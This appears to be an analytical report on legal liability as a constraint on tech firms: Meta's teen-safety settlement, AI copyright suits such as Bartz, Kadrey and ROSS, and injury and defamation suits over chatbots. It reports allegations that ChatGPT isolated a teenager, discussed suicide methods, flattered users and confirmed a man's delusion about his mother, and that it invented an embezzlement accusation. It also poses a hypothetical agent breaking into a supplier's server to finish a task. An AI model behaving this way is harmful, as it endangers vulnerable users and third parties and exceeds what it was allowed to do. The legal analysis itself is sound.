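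The forecast's first mistake would have been to treat the immunity as fixed. The states got around it by suing over Meta's own conduct, and a Massachusetts case had already shown that such a claim could proceed, as Fortune's *Meta's $17 billion teen safety settlement is really a 1% tax* (2026) points out. According to the California Attorney General, the statutes they used included California's false advertising and unfair competition laws and a 1998 federal law on children's privacy.

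It would also have been wrong about detection. The Associated Press reports that the investigation followed newspaper stories in 2021, beginning with *The Wall Street Journal*'s, that Meta knew Instagram could harm teenagers. The privacy group EPIC adds that the states relied heavily on internal research they obtained through discovery. A leak and a court order can therefore expose violations that outsiders can't see, but enforcers can't count on a leak.

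The checklist also doesn't distinguish between one determined authority and fifty. *Meta settlement marks latest state success, independent of US government* (Wilts, Vasant and colleagues, 2026) describes the settlement as part of a trend of states acting against large companies without federal help. When many authorities can sue, a company gains little from persuading one of them to stop. Meta also couldn't rely on its users for political support as Uber had, because teenagers can't vote, while their parents can.

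The table may also underrate the size of penalties. Meta told the court that it might owe as much as $1.4 trillion, which legal experts thought unlikely if not impossible, according to the Associated Press. It settled for about 1.2% of that. Reason's *A Jury Hit Meta With a $375 Million Verdict* (2026) reports that New Mexico asked its first jury for $2 billion and got less than a fifth of it. In October 2026 another verdict ordered Meta to pay the state $25 billion for deceiving Facebook users about privacy, according to PBS News' *Meta must pay New Mexico $25 billion, its biggest fine ever* (2026). That is five times the FTC's 2019 nationwide penalty, although it has yet to survive an appeal. A company can budget for a predictable fine, but it has good reason to settle when the possible penalties vary this much.

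### The checklist in order of weight

The first three features seem necessary, at least in part. The other four help, and can sometimes stand in for one another.

1. **No way out.** Look for immunities, untested defences, friendly legislatures, ballot measures and bases abroad. Check also whether claimants can plead around an immunity, as the states did with Meta.
2. **An organised claimant.** A few large victims will usually organise themselves. Scattered victims need a class action or a public authority, preferably several authorities that can act independently.
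3. **Violations that someone can detect.** Visible violations are best. Leaks and discovery can replace them, but may add years.
4. **Prior approval.** It shifts the cost of delay to the company once the authority acts. Four of the five laws with this feature in full scored a 3, and the exception was American taxi licensing, which state legislatures could rewrite.
5. **An intermediary that must comply.** This matters most when the lawbreakers are numerous, abroad or quick to change their names.
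6. **One company liable.** Eleven of the thirteen stronger laws had this feature, but so did six of the ten weaker ones.
7. **A high sum per violation.** Its main value is to make a class action worth bringing or a trial too risky to face.

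## Copyright claims against AI developers

Copyright claims against AI developers score well on most of the checklist. Publishers, record companies and film studios can pay for long lawsuits, the largest developers can pay damages, and US law sets high damages for each work. It is less clear whether developers can avoid liability. They argue that training a model is fair use, and Williams (2026) reported in November, in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, that American courts had not settled the question. Dorrell, in *The AI copyright question has no easy answers*, counts more than 50 suits by copyright owners against technology companies in the United States.

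### Obtaining works, training on them and producing output

AI developers can infringe copyright in three ways. They obtain works by scraping websites, buying books, taking licences or downloading pirated files. They copy those works many times during training. Once the model is running, its output may also be close enough to a protected work to infringe separately. A developer can be liable for one of these acts and not the others, so a reported "win" for an AI company rarely settles its liability for all three. The *Cox* ruling on secondary liability matters only for output, where a developer can argue that the customer who typed the request made the copy.

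### Anthropic's seven million books

Three authors sued Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in August 2024. According to *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), a ruling by the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic staff downloaded more than seven million copies of books from three pirate collections in 2021 and 2022. The company could have bought books, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to avoid a "legal/practice/business slog".

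Anthropic later became "not so gung ho" about training on pirated books "for legal reasons". In February 2024 it hired the former head of partnerships at Google's book-scanning project. He sent an email or two to major publishers about licences and let the talks lapse. His team instead bought millions of print books, many of them second-hand, had contractors cut off the bindings and scan the pages, and threw the paper away. The company also kept the pirated files.

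Judge William Alsup ruled on June 23, 2025, applying the four fair use factors separately to the training copies, the scanned books and the pirated library.

1. **Purpose of the use.** Courts favour a use that is "transformative", meaning that it serves a new purpose and does not replace the original. Alsup found training "exceedingly transformative" and compared the model to a reader who learns to write by reading.
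2. **Nature of the work.** Creative writing gets more protection than bare facts. This counted against Anthropic, which had picked books partly for the quality of their prose.
3. **Amount taken.** Anthropic copied whole books, which usually hurts a defendant. Alsup thought the amount reasonable, because a model needs billions of words and none of the authors' text reached the public.
4. **Effect on the market.** He found no harm of a kind that copyright law recognises.

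In Bartz v. Anthropic (2025), Judge William Alsup ruled that training on the plaintiffs' books was fair use. He ruled that scanning purchased books was also fair use, because each digital copy replaced a paper copy and nobody outside the company received it. For the pirated library, all four fair use factors weighed against Anthropic. The company could have bought the plaintiffs' books, as it later did, and it kept pirated files even after deciding not to train on them. Alsup ordered a trial on damages for the pirated copies.

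The ruling on training depended heavily on what Claude's users could see. The authors who sued did not allege that Claude had given anyone infringing text, because Anthropic had placed filters between the model and its users. Alsup compared these filters to the limits on snippets in Google Books and wrote that infringing output would make "a different case", so an output filter is part of a developer's legal defence.

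### Two judges on market harm

Two days later Judge Vince Chhabria, of the same court, decided *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025). Thirteen authors had sued Meta for training its Llama models on pirated copies of their books. Meta had first tried to buy licences, and its head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million, but only one publisher named a price. Individual authors usually hold the right to license a book for training, and no organisation sells those rights collectively. In spring 2023, after staff had taken the question to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta decided to train on files from LibGen, one of the pirate collections Anthropic had used.

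Chhabria ruled for Meta but thought that training on protected works without permission would be illegal in most cases. He disagreed with Alsup about the fourth factor, which he considered the most important. The table groups the alleged harms. It also includes the case against ROSS Intelligence, a legal search engine, which an appeals court decided in 2026.

| Alleged harm to the market | *Bartz* | *Kadrey* | *ROSS* |
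|---|---|---|---|
| The product copies or replaces the original | Not alleged | Llama could produce too little of the text to matter | Yes, ROSS was building a rival |
| Owners lose fees for licensing works as training data | Does not count | Does not count | Counted by the trial judge in 2025 |
| A flood of new works competes with the originals | Does not count | Could often decide the case, but the authors offered no evidence | Did not arise |

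The writers suing in *Bartz* had argued that AI models would cause an explosion of competing books. Alsup compared this to complaining about teaching schoolchildren to write. Chhabria called the analogy "inapt", because teaching children to write does not enable one person to produce countless books in a tiny fraction of the usual time. He expected famous books, such as Robert Caro's biography of Lyndon Johnson, to survive the competition, but not necessarily lesser-known biographies of Johnson. He wrote that AI-generated books could "prevent the next Agatha Christie from getting noticed".

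Chhabria is right that the scale is different, but his theory does not link the copying to the harm. Even if a model had never been trained on one novelist's spy stories, it could flood the market for spy stories after training on other people's. An author might answer that courts applying the fourth factor consider what would happen if everyone could copy in this way, so she need not isolate the effect of her own books. Andres Guadamuz, an intellectual property scholar whom Dorrell interviewed, has a more basic objection, that copyright "is not meant to insulate creators from competition". No appeals court has chosen between these positions.

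Both judges refused to count lost licence fees as harm to the authors. Counting them would be circular, because an author loses a fee for training only if the law requires the developer to pay one, which is what the court is trying to decide. This objection gets weaker as more developers buy licences, because authors can then point to an actual market for them.

The judges also treated piracy differently. Alsup regarded building a library of pirated copies as a separate use, while Chhabria treated Meta's downloads as a step towards training and excused them on that ground. He left open a claim that Meta had also shared pirated files with others while downloading them. Meta's victory bound only the thirteen authors who sued, because theirs was not a class action, whereas Anthropic soon faced a class of plaintiffs.

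### What the settlement cost Anthropic

In July 2025 Alsup allowed the authors to sue on behalf of everyone with an eligible book in two of the pirate collections. In September Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, and according to Williams the settlement got final approval in July 2026. It covers about 482,000 books and pays roughly $3,100 for each before legal fees, and many authors have to split their share with a publisher.

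The class covered far fewer books than the seven million copies because many files were duplicates and only books that their owners had registered with the US Copyright Office on time were included. The cost test takes the number of violations as given, but here that number fell by more than 90% before anyone discussed a price.

Statutory damages for 482,000 works could have ranged from about $360 million, at the minimum of $750 each, to about $72 billion, at the $150,000 maximum for wilful infringement. Anthropic paid about four times the minimum and 2% of the maximum. It had good reason to avoid a jury, because even $10,000 a book would have come to $4.8 billion, about a year's revenue at the time.

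The settlement required Anthropic to destroy the files it had downloaded from the two collections, and any copies of them, subject to its duty to preserve evidence. Anthropic did not have to destroy or retrain a model, and it kept the books it had bought and scanned. The settlement released Anthropic only from claims over its conduct up to August 2025. It did not release claims over Claude's output or license future training.

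The $1.5 billion settlement was a much larger share of Anthropic's value and revenue when the company agreed to pay it than it was later. That week, investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion, and its revenue was running at about $5 billion a year. The settlement was 0.8% of its value and 30% of a year's revenue, a serious sum for a company that was losing money. By April 2026, Anthropic put its revenue at more than $30 billion a year, and at that rate $1.5 billion was about 18 days' sales. In November 2026, after its first day on the stock market, the company was worth about $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press, and the settlement was less than 0.1% of that.

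The cost of obtaining the books lawfully is a better comparison. If buying and scanning a second-hand book costs $20 (an invented figure), seven million would have cost $140 million, less than a tenth of what piracy cost. Licences would have cost even more. In 2024 HarperCollins offered its authors a deal, reportedly with Microsoft, that paid $5,000 per title for three years, split between author and publisher. At that price, licensing 482,000 books would cost $2.4 billion.

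Alsup's ruling and the settlement therefore give developers a strong reason not to pirate books, but little reason to license them. The sensible course is to buy used books and scan them, as Anthropic had already done, and authors earn nothing from those sales.

The comparison leaves out the value of the time Anthropic gained by using pirated books. It had its pirated library by 2022 and did not begin buying print books in bulk until 2024. If those two years helped it keep up with OpenAI, they may have been worth far more than $1.5 billion, though nobody outside the company could calculate the amount.

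### The search engine that lost

ROSS Intelligence built a search engine for lawyers. A user typed a legal question in plain language, and the software returned relevant passages from about ten million court opinions, which are free of copyright. ROSS's competitor Westlaw, owned by Thomson Reuters, covers the same opinions but adds headnotes, in which Westlaw's editors briefly summarize each legal point.

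To train its software, ROSS paid a contractor for about 25,000 memos. Each contained a legal question and four to six passages from court opinions, labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant answers. The contractor's writers used thousands of headnotes to frame the questions, and the "great" answers were mostly the passages Westlaw had linked to those headnotes.

In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia, held on September 29, 2026, that ROSS's copying of 2,243 Westlaw headnotes was not fair use. The opinion described the dispute as "no more than an ordinary copyright case" (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026). ROSS had used Westlaw's material to build a direct competitor with a very similar purpose.

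ROSS's best argument was that no customer saw a headnote. As Brinsa (2026) explains in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, the court looked beyond the training step to the finished product. Westlaw uses headnotes to help people find the law, and ROSS used them to build a product that does the same, so the use was "minimally transformative, at best". It didn't help ROSS that it had taken fewer than one in 10,000 of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes. ROSS could have written its questions from the free opinions, but it used the headnotes because that was quicker, and the court said that "ease is not a justification for copying".

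The Third Circuit's standard poses a problem for developers of language models. Alsup accepted that Anthropic could have trained its models without the authors' books, by spending more on staff writers, engineers and electricity, but he still found the copying reasonable. A judge who applied the Third Circuit's standard strictly might not. But a company that needs billions of words of good prose lacks the obvious free substitute that ROSS had.

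The court deliberately left open the main question about generative AI, stressing that ROSS's software wrote nothing new. It compared the purpose of the copied work with the purpose of the finished product, but a general-purpose model has no single purpose. It might answer a reader's question about this morning's news, as a newspaper does, and then correct somebody's code. Courts could decide such cases product by product, or even feature by feature.

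Lawyers expect developers' opponents to test the Third Circuit's reasoning in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026) gives the copyright owners' view. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) objects that the headnotes should not have qualified for copyright, under the rule that nobody can own the wording of an idea with only a few possible phrasings. The decision binds federal courts only in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands, while most of the large AI suits are in California and New York.

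Thomson Reuters sued ROSS in 2020. ROSS closed in 2021, blaming the cost of the suit, long before it lost the case and five years before the appeal. Copyright scores a 3 for ROSS, but legal fees closed the company, and fees on that scale would not be a problem for OpenAI or Google.

### News publishers against OpenAI

The most important pending American case combines suits against OpenAI and Microsoft by authors and news publishers, including *The New York Times*, before Judge Sidney Stein in New York. *AI and Copyrights* (2026), by the technology trade association CCIA, calls it the most important opportunity yet to resolve the fair use question. In October 2026 the parties were arguing over whether the judge could decide that question without a jury.

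In some circumstances, ChatGPT reproduced *Times* articles almost word for word. The plaintiffs in *Bartz* and *Kadrey* lacked such evidence. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Dorrell that this gives the *Times* a stronger case than many other plaintiffs have had. OpenAI has replied that the newspaper obtained these results with contrived prompts that ordinary readers would not use.

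Copyright owners are also trying to reopen the points they lost in California. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents them, argues in a brief that training isn't transformative and that a robust market in training licences already exists. It relies on a 2023 Supreme Court decision about Andy Warhol's portrait of the musician Prince, which Warhol based on a photograph. The Court held that when Warhol's foundation licensed the portrait to a magazine, the portrait served much the same purpose as the photograph. The Alliance argues that this decision undermines the older rulings on which developers depend. It also asks the New York court to weigh knowing use of pirated material heavily against fair use, which would bring the court closer to Alsup's position than to Chhabria's.

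Discovery has itself been a burden. The court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations, stripped of names, so that the plaintiffs could look for copied text. OpenAI objected that this invaded its users' privacy. The *Times* has also asked for the destruction of models trained on its articles, which no court has yet ordered.

### Music and film

Music publishers led by Concord and Universal sued Anthropic in October 2023 because Claude would reproduce song lyrics. Anthropic agreed to keep filters meant to prevent this while the case continued, but in March 2025 a judge refused to stop it from training on lyrics until the case was decided. The publishers then learned of the pirate downloads through *Bartz*. In January 2026 they filed a second suit, over more than 20,000 songs, and said damages could exceed $3 billion, the statutory maximum for 20,000 works.

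Record companies have had more effect on smaller developers. In 2024 they sued Suno and Udio, whose models generate complete songs. Udio settled with Universal in October 2025 and promptly stopped letting users download the songs they had made. Suno settled with Warner a month later and promised to replace its existing models with new ones trained on licensed music. These are real changes to a main product and rate a clear 2. Suno's promise comes close to a 3 for the old models.

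Disney and Universal sued the image generator Midjourney in June 2025, and Warner Bros. followed in September. Their complaints show pictures of characters such as Darth Vader and Shrek, generated by prompting Midjourney, beside stills from the films. Midjourney is directly liable if it made those pictures, unless it has a defence, but if its customers made them, the studios have to meet the strict test in *Cox* to hold it liable.

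Midjourney has asked the court to narrow the case, citing *Cox*. The studios replied that Midjourney was misreading the decision, which they say still allows claims that a company intentionally promoted infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. The comparison with Cox also seems weak on the facts, because an internet provider carries whatever its subscribers send, whereas Midjourney selected the training pictures and its own model generates the images.

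### Munich and London

Two European courts reached opposite results within a week of each other in November 2025. In London, the High Court largely rejected Getty Images' case against Stability AI, the developer of an image generator. During the trial, Getty had dropped its claim about training because it could not show that any training had taken place in Britain. It argued instead that the model itself was an infringing copy that Stability had brought into the country. The judge disagreed because the model did not store any of Getty's photographs. Getty won only a narrow trademark claim over its watermarks, and later got permission to appeal.

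A regional court in Munich ruled against OpenAI in a suit by GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters. ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known German songs in response to simple requests. The court concluded that the model had memorised the lyrics and therefore contained copies of them. It also held OpenAI, not the user, responsible for the output. The decision was open to appeal.

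The courts differed partly because the Munich court had evidence that the model reproduced song lyrics, while the London court had nothing comparable. On the London court's view, a developer can train a model abroad and sell it in Britain without infringing. Training abroad would not help a developer on the Munich court's view, because a model that has memorised a song is a copy wherever it was trained.

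### How much developers have changed

The clearest change is in where developers get training data. Anthropic switched from pirate sites to buying books for legal reasons, before anyone had sued it over books, so copyright scores a 2 for its effect on Anthropic's sourcing. A year earlier, Meta had moved from licence talks to using a pirate library, and on the record in *Kadrey* it faced no penalty for doing so.

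Developers have also bought licences. News Corp's 2024 agreement with OpenAI was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years, and the *Times*, while suing OpenAI, licensed its articles to Amazon for a reported $20 million or more a year. Some of this money buys things that copyright doesn't control, such as fresh articles in a convenient format, so the deals don't prove that developers feel legally obliged to pay. The deals also favour large copyright owners, because a publisher with a big archive can negotiate, as record companies did with YouTube, while a single novelist depends on a class action.

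Output filters also score a 2. For example, when OpenAI launched its Sora 2 video app on September 30, 2025, users could make videos of well-known characters unless the owner had opted out. Within days, after protests from the film industry, OpenAI said it would move towards asking owners for permission first. However, a filter costs developers little and leaves the model's general abilities intact.

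The grade for training itself is only a 1. Developers pay lawyers and sometimes settlements, and they keep training. None of these cases has taken a frontier language model off the market, and there is no public evidence that one has delayed a release. The cases may have had effects that were not made public, since a company that drops a dataset on its lawyers' advice has no reason to announce it. Developers have become more secretive about their training data. When Meta released the first Llama model in February 2023, it named its sources, including Books3, a collection of pirated books. It said much less about the sources for Llama 2 five months later. This secrecy makes violations harder to detect without a lawsuit.

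An appeals court could still rule that training generative models is not fair use. Chhabria expects that developers would then pay copyright owners and continue, and he called the suggestion that such rulings would stop the technology "ridiculous". Meta's own figures support this view. It once considered spending $100 million on books, which is about 0.02% of the $460 billion in its lowest forecast of ten-year revenue from generative AI. The actual cost would be much higher, since books are only part of the training data and owners would charge more once they could refuse. A company of Meta's size could probably still afford it. A start-up might not, in which case a defeat for the AI industry would mainly leave frontier development to the companies already ahead.

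## Injury and defamation claims over AI systems

Injury and defamation claims could constrain AI developers more than copyright claims, because a developer that loses a copyright case can usually pay for a licence and continue, but it can't buy permission in advance to injure or defame people. Injury and defamation claims against platforms mostly failed because Section 230 gave the platforms immunity. That immunity is much less secure for a chatbot's answers, because they come from the company's own model.

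### Section 230 and a model's own output

The statute protects a service only for information "provided by another information content provider" (quoted in Schneier 2026, *AI and Liability*). It defines such a provider as anyone responsible for creating the information, even in part. If ChatGPT generates an accusation of theft, OpenAI has at least partly created it. *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen 2026) concludes that AI companies probably can't rely on the statute for what their chatbots write. Ron Wyden and Christopher Cox, the statute's two main authors, have said much the same.

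The contrary argument is that other people supply most of the raw material, since a model learns from text that others wrote and responds to a prompt that the user wrote. Courts have protected search engines that show snippets of other people's pages, and an AI summary could be seen as a more elaborate snippet. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (Abiri, 2025) supports the comparison by treating generative AI as the next step after search engines and social media, although Abiri wants to reform liability shields so that companies have more reason to limit harmful content. *The Changing Landscape of AI Regulation in the United States* (Gilchrist) argues that the Supreme Court should have endorsed a broad reading of Section 230 in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), a case about recommended videos that the Court decided without interpreting the statute. But Gilchrist is mainly concerned with recommendation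 systems, which choose among posts that other people wrote.

The snippet argument is strongest when a chatbot quotes or closely summarises a web page, and very weak when the model invents an accusation, because nobody else provided it. Developers seem to know this, since Character.AI relied on the First Amendment and not on Section 230 when it asked a judge to dismiss the first major suit over a chatbot user's death.

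### The suits over users' deaths

Character.AI let people chat with bots that imitated celebrities and fictional characters. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company in Florida over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had become attached to one of the bots. Character.AI agreed to settle her case and four others in early 2026, according to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026).

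Most of the later suits are against OpenAI. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide, filed *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025) that August. They allege that ChatGPT first helped him with homework, then became his closest confidant, drew him away from his family and discussed methods of suicide with him. In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, as National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) quotes a motion covering eight of them. Five of the eight concerned deaths, and two of the dead were minors. In October Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the families, announced three more suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old. By then the litigation over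 AI was in discovery and heading for jury trials, according to VandeHei and Allen.

The Raines' main claims are negligence and strict product liability. The jury decides whether the company took reasonable care for the negligence claim, and whether the product was defective, however careful the company was, for the strict liability claim. The family must also prove that the carelessness or defect caused a kind of harm for which the law awards damages.

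### Duty and defect

A company generally owes reasonable care to people whom its product could foreseeably injure. The family of someone who told a chatbot about suicidal thoughts can therefore establish a duty fairly easily. Establishing one is harder when the user attacks somebody else, because American law seldom requires anyone to prevent another person's crime. OpenAI is relying on that principle in a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

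In 1976, California's Supreme Court made an exception for psychotherapists, requiring a therapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person to take reasonable steps to protect that person. Claimants could ask courts to impose a similar duty when a chatbot has acted as a user's therapist. OpenAI would answer that a therapist knows a few dozen patients well, while ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, many of whom are writing fiction or joking. But software can check all of those conversations, which no therapist could do.

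Four of the eight cases in the motion rely on negligence per se, in which breaking a safety statute is itself proof of carelessness. Such claims could extend to medical licensing laws. In a suit from October 2026, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT effectively practised medicine without a licence by designing a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. Medical licensing is a prior approval rule, like the one that stopped 23andMe's health reports, but here her family is trying to enforce it after her death.

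Strict liability applies to products, and courts have traditionally refused to extend it to services or to the ideas in a book. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway treated Character.AI's app as a product where Garcia's claims concerned its design, such as the lack of proper age checks, but not where they concerned the ideas its bots expressed. She was also not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the bots' output was speech under the First Amendment. *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), a set of slides on the ruling, explains that the product label matters because it brings in a well-developed body of law under which juries have sometimes awarded punitive damages. But the case settled before an appeals court could review the ruling, which does not bind other judges.

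A claimant who gets past that question still has to show a defect. One test is whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, and *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (Ayanian, 2026) applies it to chatbots. California courts can also ask whether a design's risks outweigh its benefits, given the safer designs available. The features the Raines call dangerous include ChatGPT's memory for personal details, humanlike manner, flattery and tendency to prolong conversations. They also allege that OpenAI's systems tracked their son's decline but never stopped the conversations.

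A safer chatbot might end such a conversation or alert a parent. But some people who write about despair have nobody else to talk to, and a false alarm can do real damage. An older version of the same product may give claimants a better comparison. According to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), the family of Zane Shamblin, who died at 23, blame ChatGPT as it was after its upgrade to the GPT-4o model. If the previous version was safer and nearly as useful, OpenAI can hardly argue that no safer design existed.

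### Causation and damage

OpenAI mainly argues in *Raine* that ChatGPT did not cause the death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports its claims that the chatbot directed the boy more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. OpenAI also argues that he misused ChatGPT and broke its terms of service (Malik, *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*).

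Courts used to treat a suicide as a free act that broke the link between a defendant's fault and the death, but many now let a jury decide whether the defendant should have foreseen it. California juries can also divide the blame, so misuse may reduce an award without ending the claim. The 100 referrals could help either side, because they show both that OpenAI had built a safeguard and that ChatGPT repeatedly detected the danger and kept the conversation going.

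Unlike the teenagers who sued Meta over an endless feed, these families have an exact transcript of the chatbot's messages. But the transcript can't show what the user would have done without those messages.

Injury claims over AI systems can depend heavily on how the harm was caused, as two deaths in one family show. Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother and then himself in August 2025. His estate alleges that ChatGPT had confirmed his belief that she was spying on him, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Her estate sued in state court and his in federal court. OpenAI asked the federal judge to dismiss or pause the son's case, but the judge refused because he had "substantial doubt" that the mother's case would resolve it, Courthouse News reports. The ruling was purely procedural,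 but a jury could well find that ChatGPT contributed to one death and not the other.

A death clearly counts as damage, but three of the eight cases in the San Francisco motion do not allege a death. People who survived a delusion or a breakdown have a harder case to make, because negligence law restricts claims for emotional harm without physical injury. Even successful claims may have little financial effect on OpenAI, which was valued at $300 billion after GPT-4o's launch, according to the Raines' complaint. An award of $6 million, like the one KGM won against Meta and YouTube, would be 0.002% of that, so only a large number of cases or very large punitive damages would be a serious cost.

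The suits have nevertheless coincided with changes to the products. In late 2025 Character.AI barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its bots, leaving them only one-off stories and videos. Injury law scores a 3 for that feature, although an investigation by senators and the company's need to repair its reputation may also have prompted the change. OpenAI introduced parental controls a month after the Raines sued, which supports a provisional 2. Both companies continued to offer adults the same kind of conversation.

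Courts can grant injunctions faster than they award damages. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because her former boyfriend had allegedly used ChatGPT to harass her. Within about a week a judge ordered the company to keep his account locked, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). OpenAI had already suspended the account, so the order only prevented the company from restoring it.

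### False statements about people

In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for the AI summaries above its search results. Google argued that users could check the answers and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected this argument and called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities", as Schneier reports.

Schneier thinks the ruling could be devastating for the feature if it stands. Tests found mistakes in about 10% of the summaries, and Google handles more than five trillion searches a year, so he calculates that it produces 16,000 faulty summaries every second. That figure is too high because it assumes every search produces a summary. Very few mistakes are defamatory, either. But even if only a tenth of searches produced a summary and one in a million faulty summaries were defamatory, there would be about 50,000 defamatory summaries a year. The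 Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac has already sued Google in Ontario over a summary that falsely identified him as a sex offender.

An American court accepted an argument much like the one the German court rejected. In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it invented an allegation that Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, had embezzled money from a gun-rights group. Walters sued OpenAI, and in May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled against him without a trial. She found that a reasonable reader who had seen ChatGPT's warnings about errors would not have taken the statement as fact, and that the journalist had not believed it. Walters also could not show that OpenAI had been careless or that he had lost anything.

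OpenAI won under ordinary defamation law, so even if a court holds that Section 230 does not cover AI output, most victims could still recover nothing. But the facts were unusually good for OpenAI, because only one person read the false statement and he quickly checked it. A false summary at the top of a search page may reach an employer or a concert promoter who never checks. So far, American defamation law has imposed no constraint on developers apart from legal fees.

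### Public warnings as evidence

Injury cases often depend on what the defendant could foresee, and punitive damages often depend on whether it knew of a danger and went ahead regardless. AI companies have published more about the dangers of their own products than most industries do. VandeHei and Allen imagine a lawyer reading a jury the warnings of Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, and then pointing out that they sold the product anyway.

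The value of such a warning depends on how specific it is. A statement that AI might one day endanger humanity does little to prove that a company foresaw a particular teenager's death. OpenAI provided more useful evidence in October 2025, when it estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. A claimant can use that number to prove that OpenAI knew of the risk, though OpenAI can also use it to argue that many of those people were in danger before they opened the app.

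VandeHei and Allen expect companies' lawyers to press for less candour, since the most honest company creates the most evidence against itself. US evidence rules address a similar problem by generally barring claimants from using a safety improvement made after an accident to prove that the earlier product was defective, because companies might otherwise hesitate to make improvements. No such rule covers a warning or a test result published before the accident.

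Staying silent about a danger is also risky for a developer. Meta's legal trouble with the states grew out of internal research it had not disclosed, and a jury is likely to punish concealment more harshly than an open warning. A developer that acted on its own warnings can also argue that they show it took the danger seriously. Liability is probably most likely to discourage research that a company has not yet started, because a lawyer can advise against running a test but can't safely destroy its results.

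### Damage by autonomous agents

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions itself, such as sending emails, buying things or running code. In 2026 a hack involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, drew wide attention to what happens when agents cause harm. VandeHei and Allen quote the technology chief of a Wall Street hedge fund as saying that his first call after any breach of his firm's systems would be to its lawyer.

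Suppose an accounting firm gives an AI agent a routine task, and the agent breaks into a supplier's server to finish it. The supplier could sue the firm that ran the agent or the developer that made it. The firm can't easily blame the software. Air Canada tried this in 2024, after its chatbot promised a passenger a discount that the airline would not honour. It argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, but a Canadian tribunal ruled for the passenger. Schneier would apply the same principle to agents, making whoever deploys one responsible for its actions, as an employer is for an employee's.

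The claim against the developer is less certain. The federal computer-crime statute lets victims of a break-in sue, but it requires intentional access, and no person in this example intended the break-in. To win in negligence, the supplier would have to show that reasonable care would have prevented it. Hawthorne asks in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* whether negligence is an adequate basis for liability if careful use of agents can't eliminate the risk to outsiders. Under negligence, a developer that had taken every known precaution would owe nothing, and the supplier would bear the loss. But Monroy warns in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that juries may treat an agent's unexpected conduct as foreseeable, and as evidence of weak safeguards.

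The supplier's customers would have a weaker claim. If the break-in only interrupts their business, most states bar them from recovering purely financial losses in negligence, partly because such losses can spread without limit. An agent that took down a payment network could therefore cause billions of dollars in losses that almost nobody could sue over.

The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced in September 2025, would settle some of these questions. It would class AI systems as products and let injured people, the states and the US attorney general sue developers for defective design or failure to warn. Developers could not use contract terms to escape liability. A business that deployed a system would share that liability if it had substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. Claimants would still have to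 prove that an agent's surprising act resulted from a defect. Congress could instead override the state laws on which most of these claims rest.

### What a bankrupt developer can pay

A plaintiff who wins a claim can collect only what the defendant is able to pay. Character.AI was valued at $1 billion in 2023 but filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Egypt Independent reported that it had assets of between $50 million and $100 million, and Law360 reported debts of more than $50 million in *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*.

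Character.AI's chief executive blamed its bankruptcy on "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). The company spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). It would probably have been in trouble even without lawsuits, so the bankruptcy is weak evidence that injury law can close a chatbot company.

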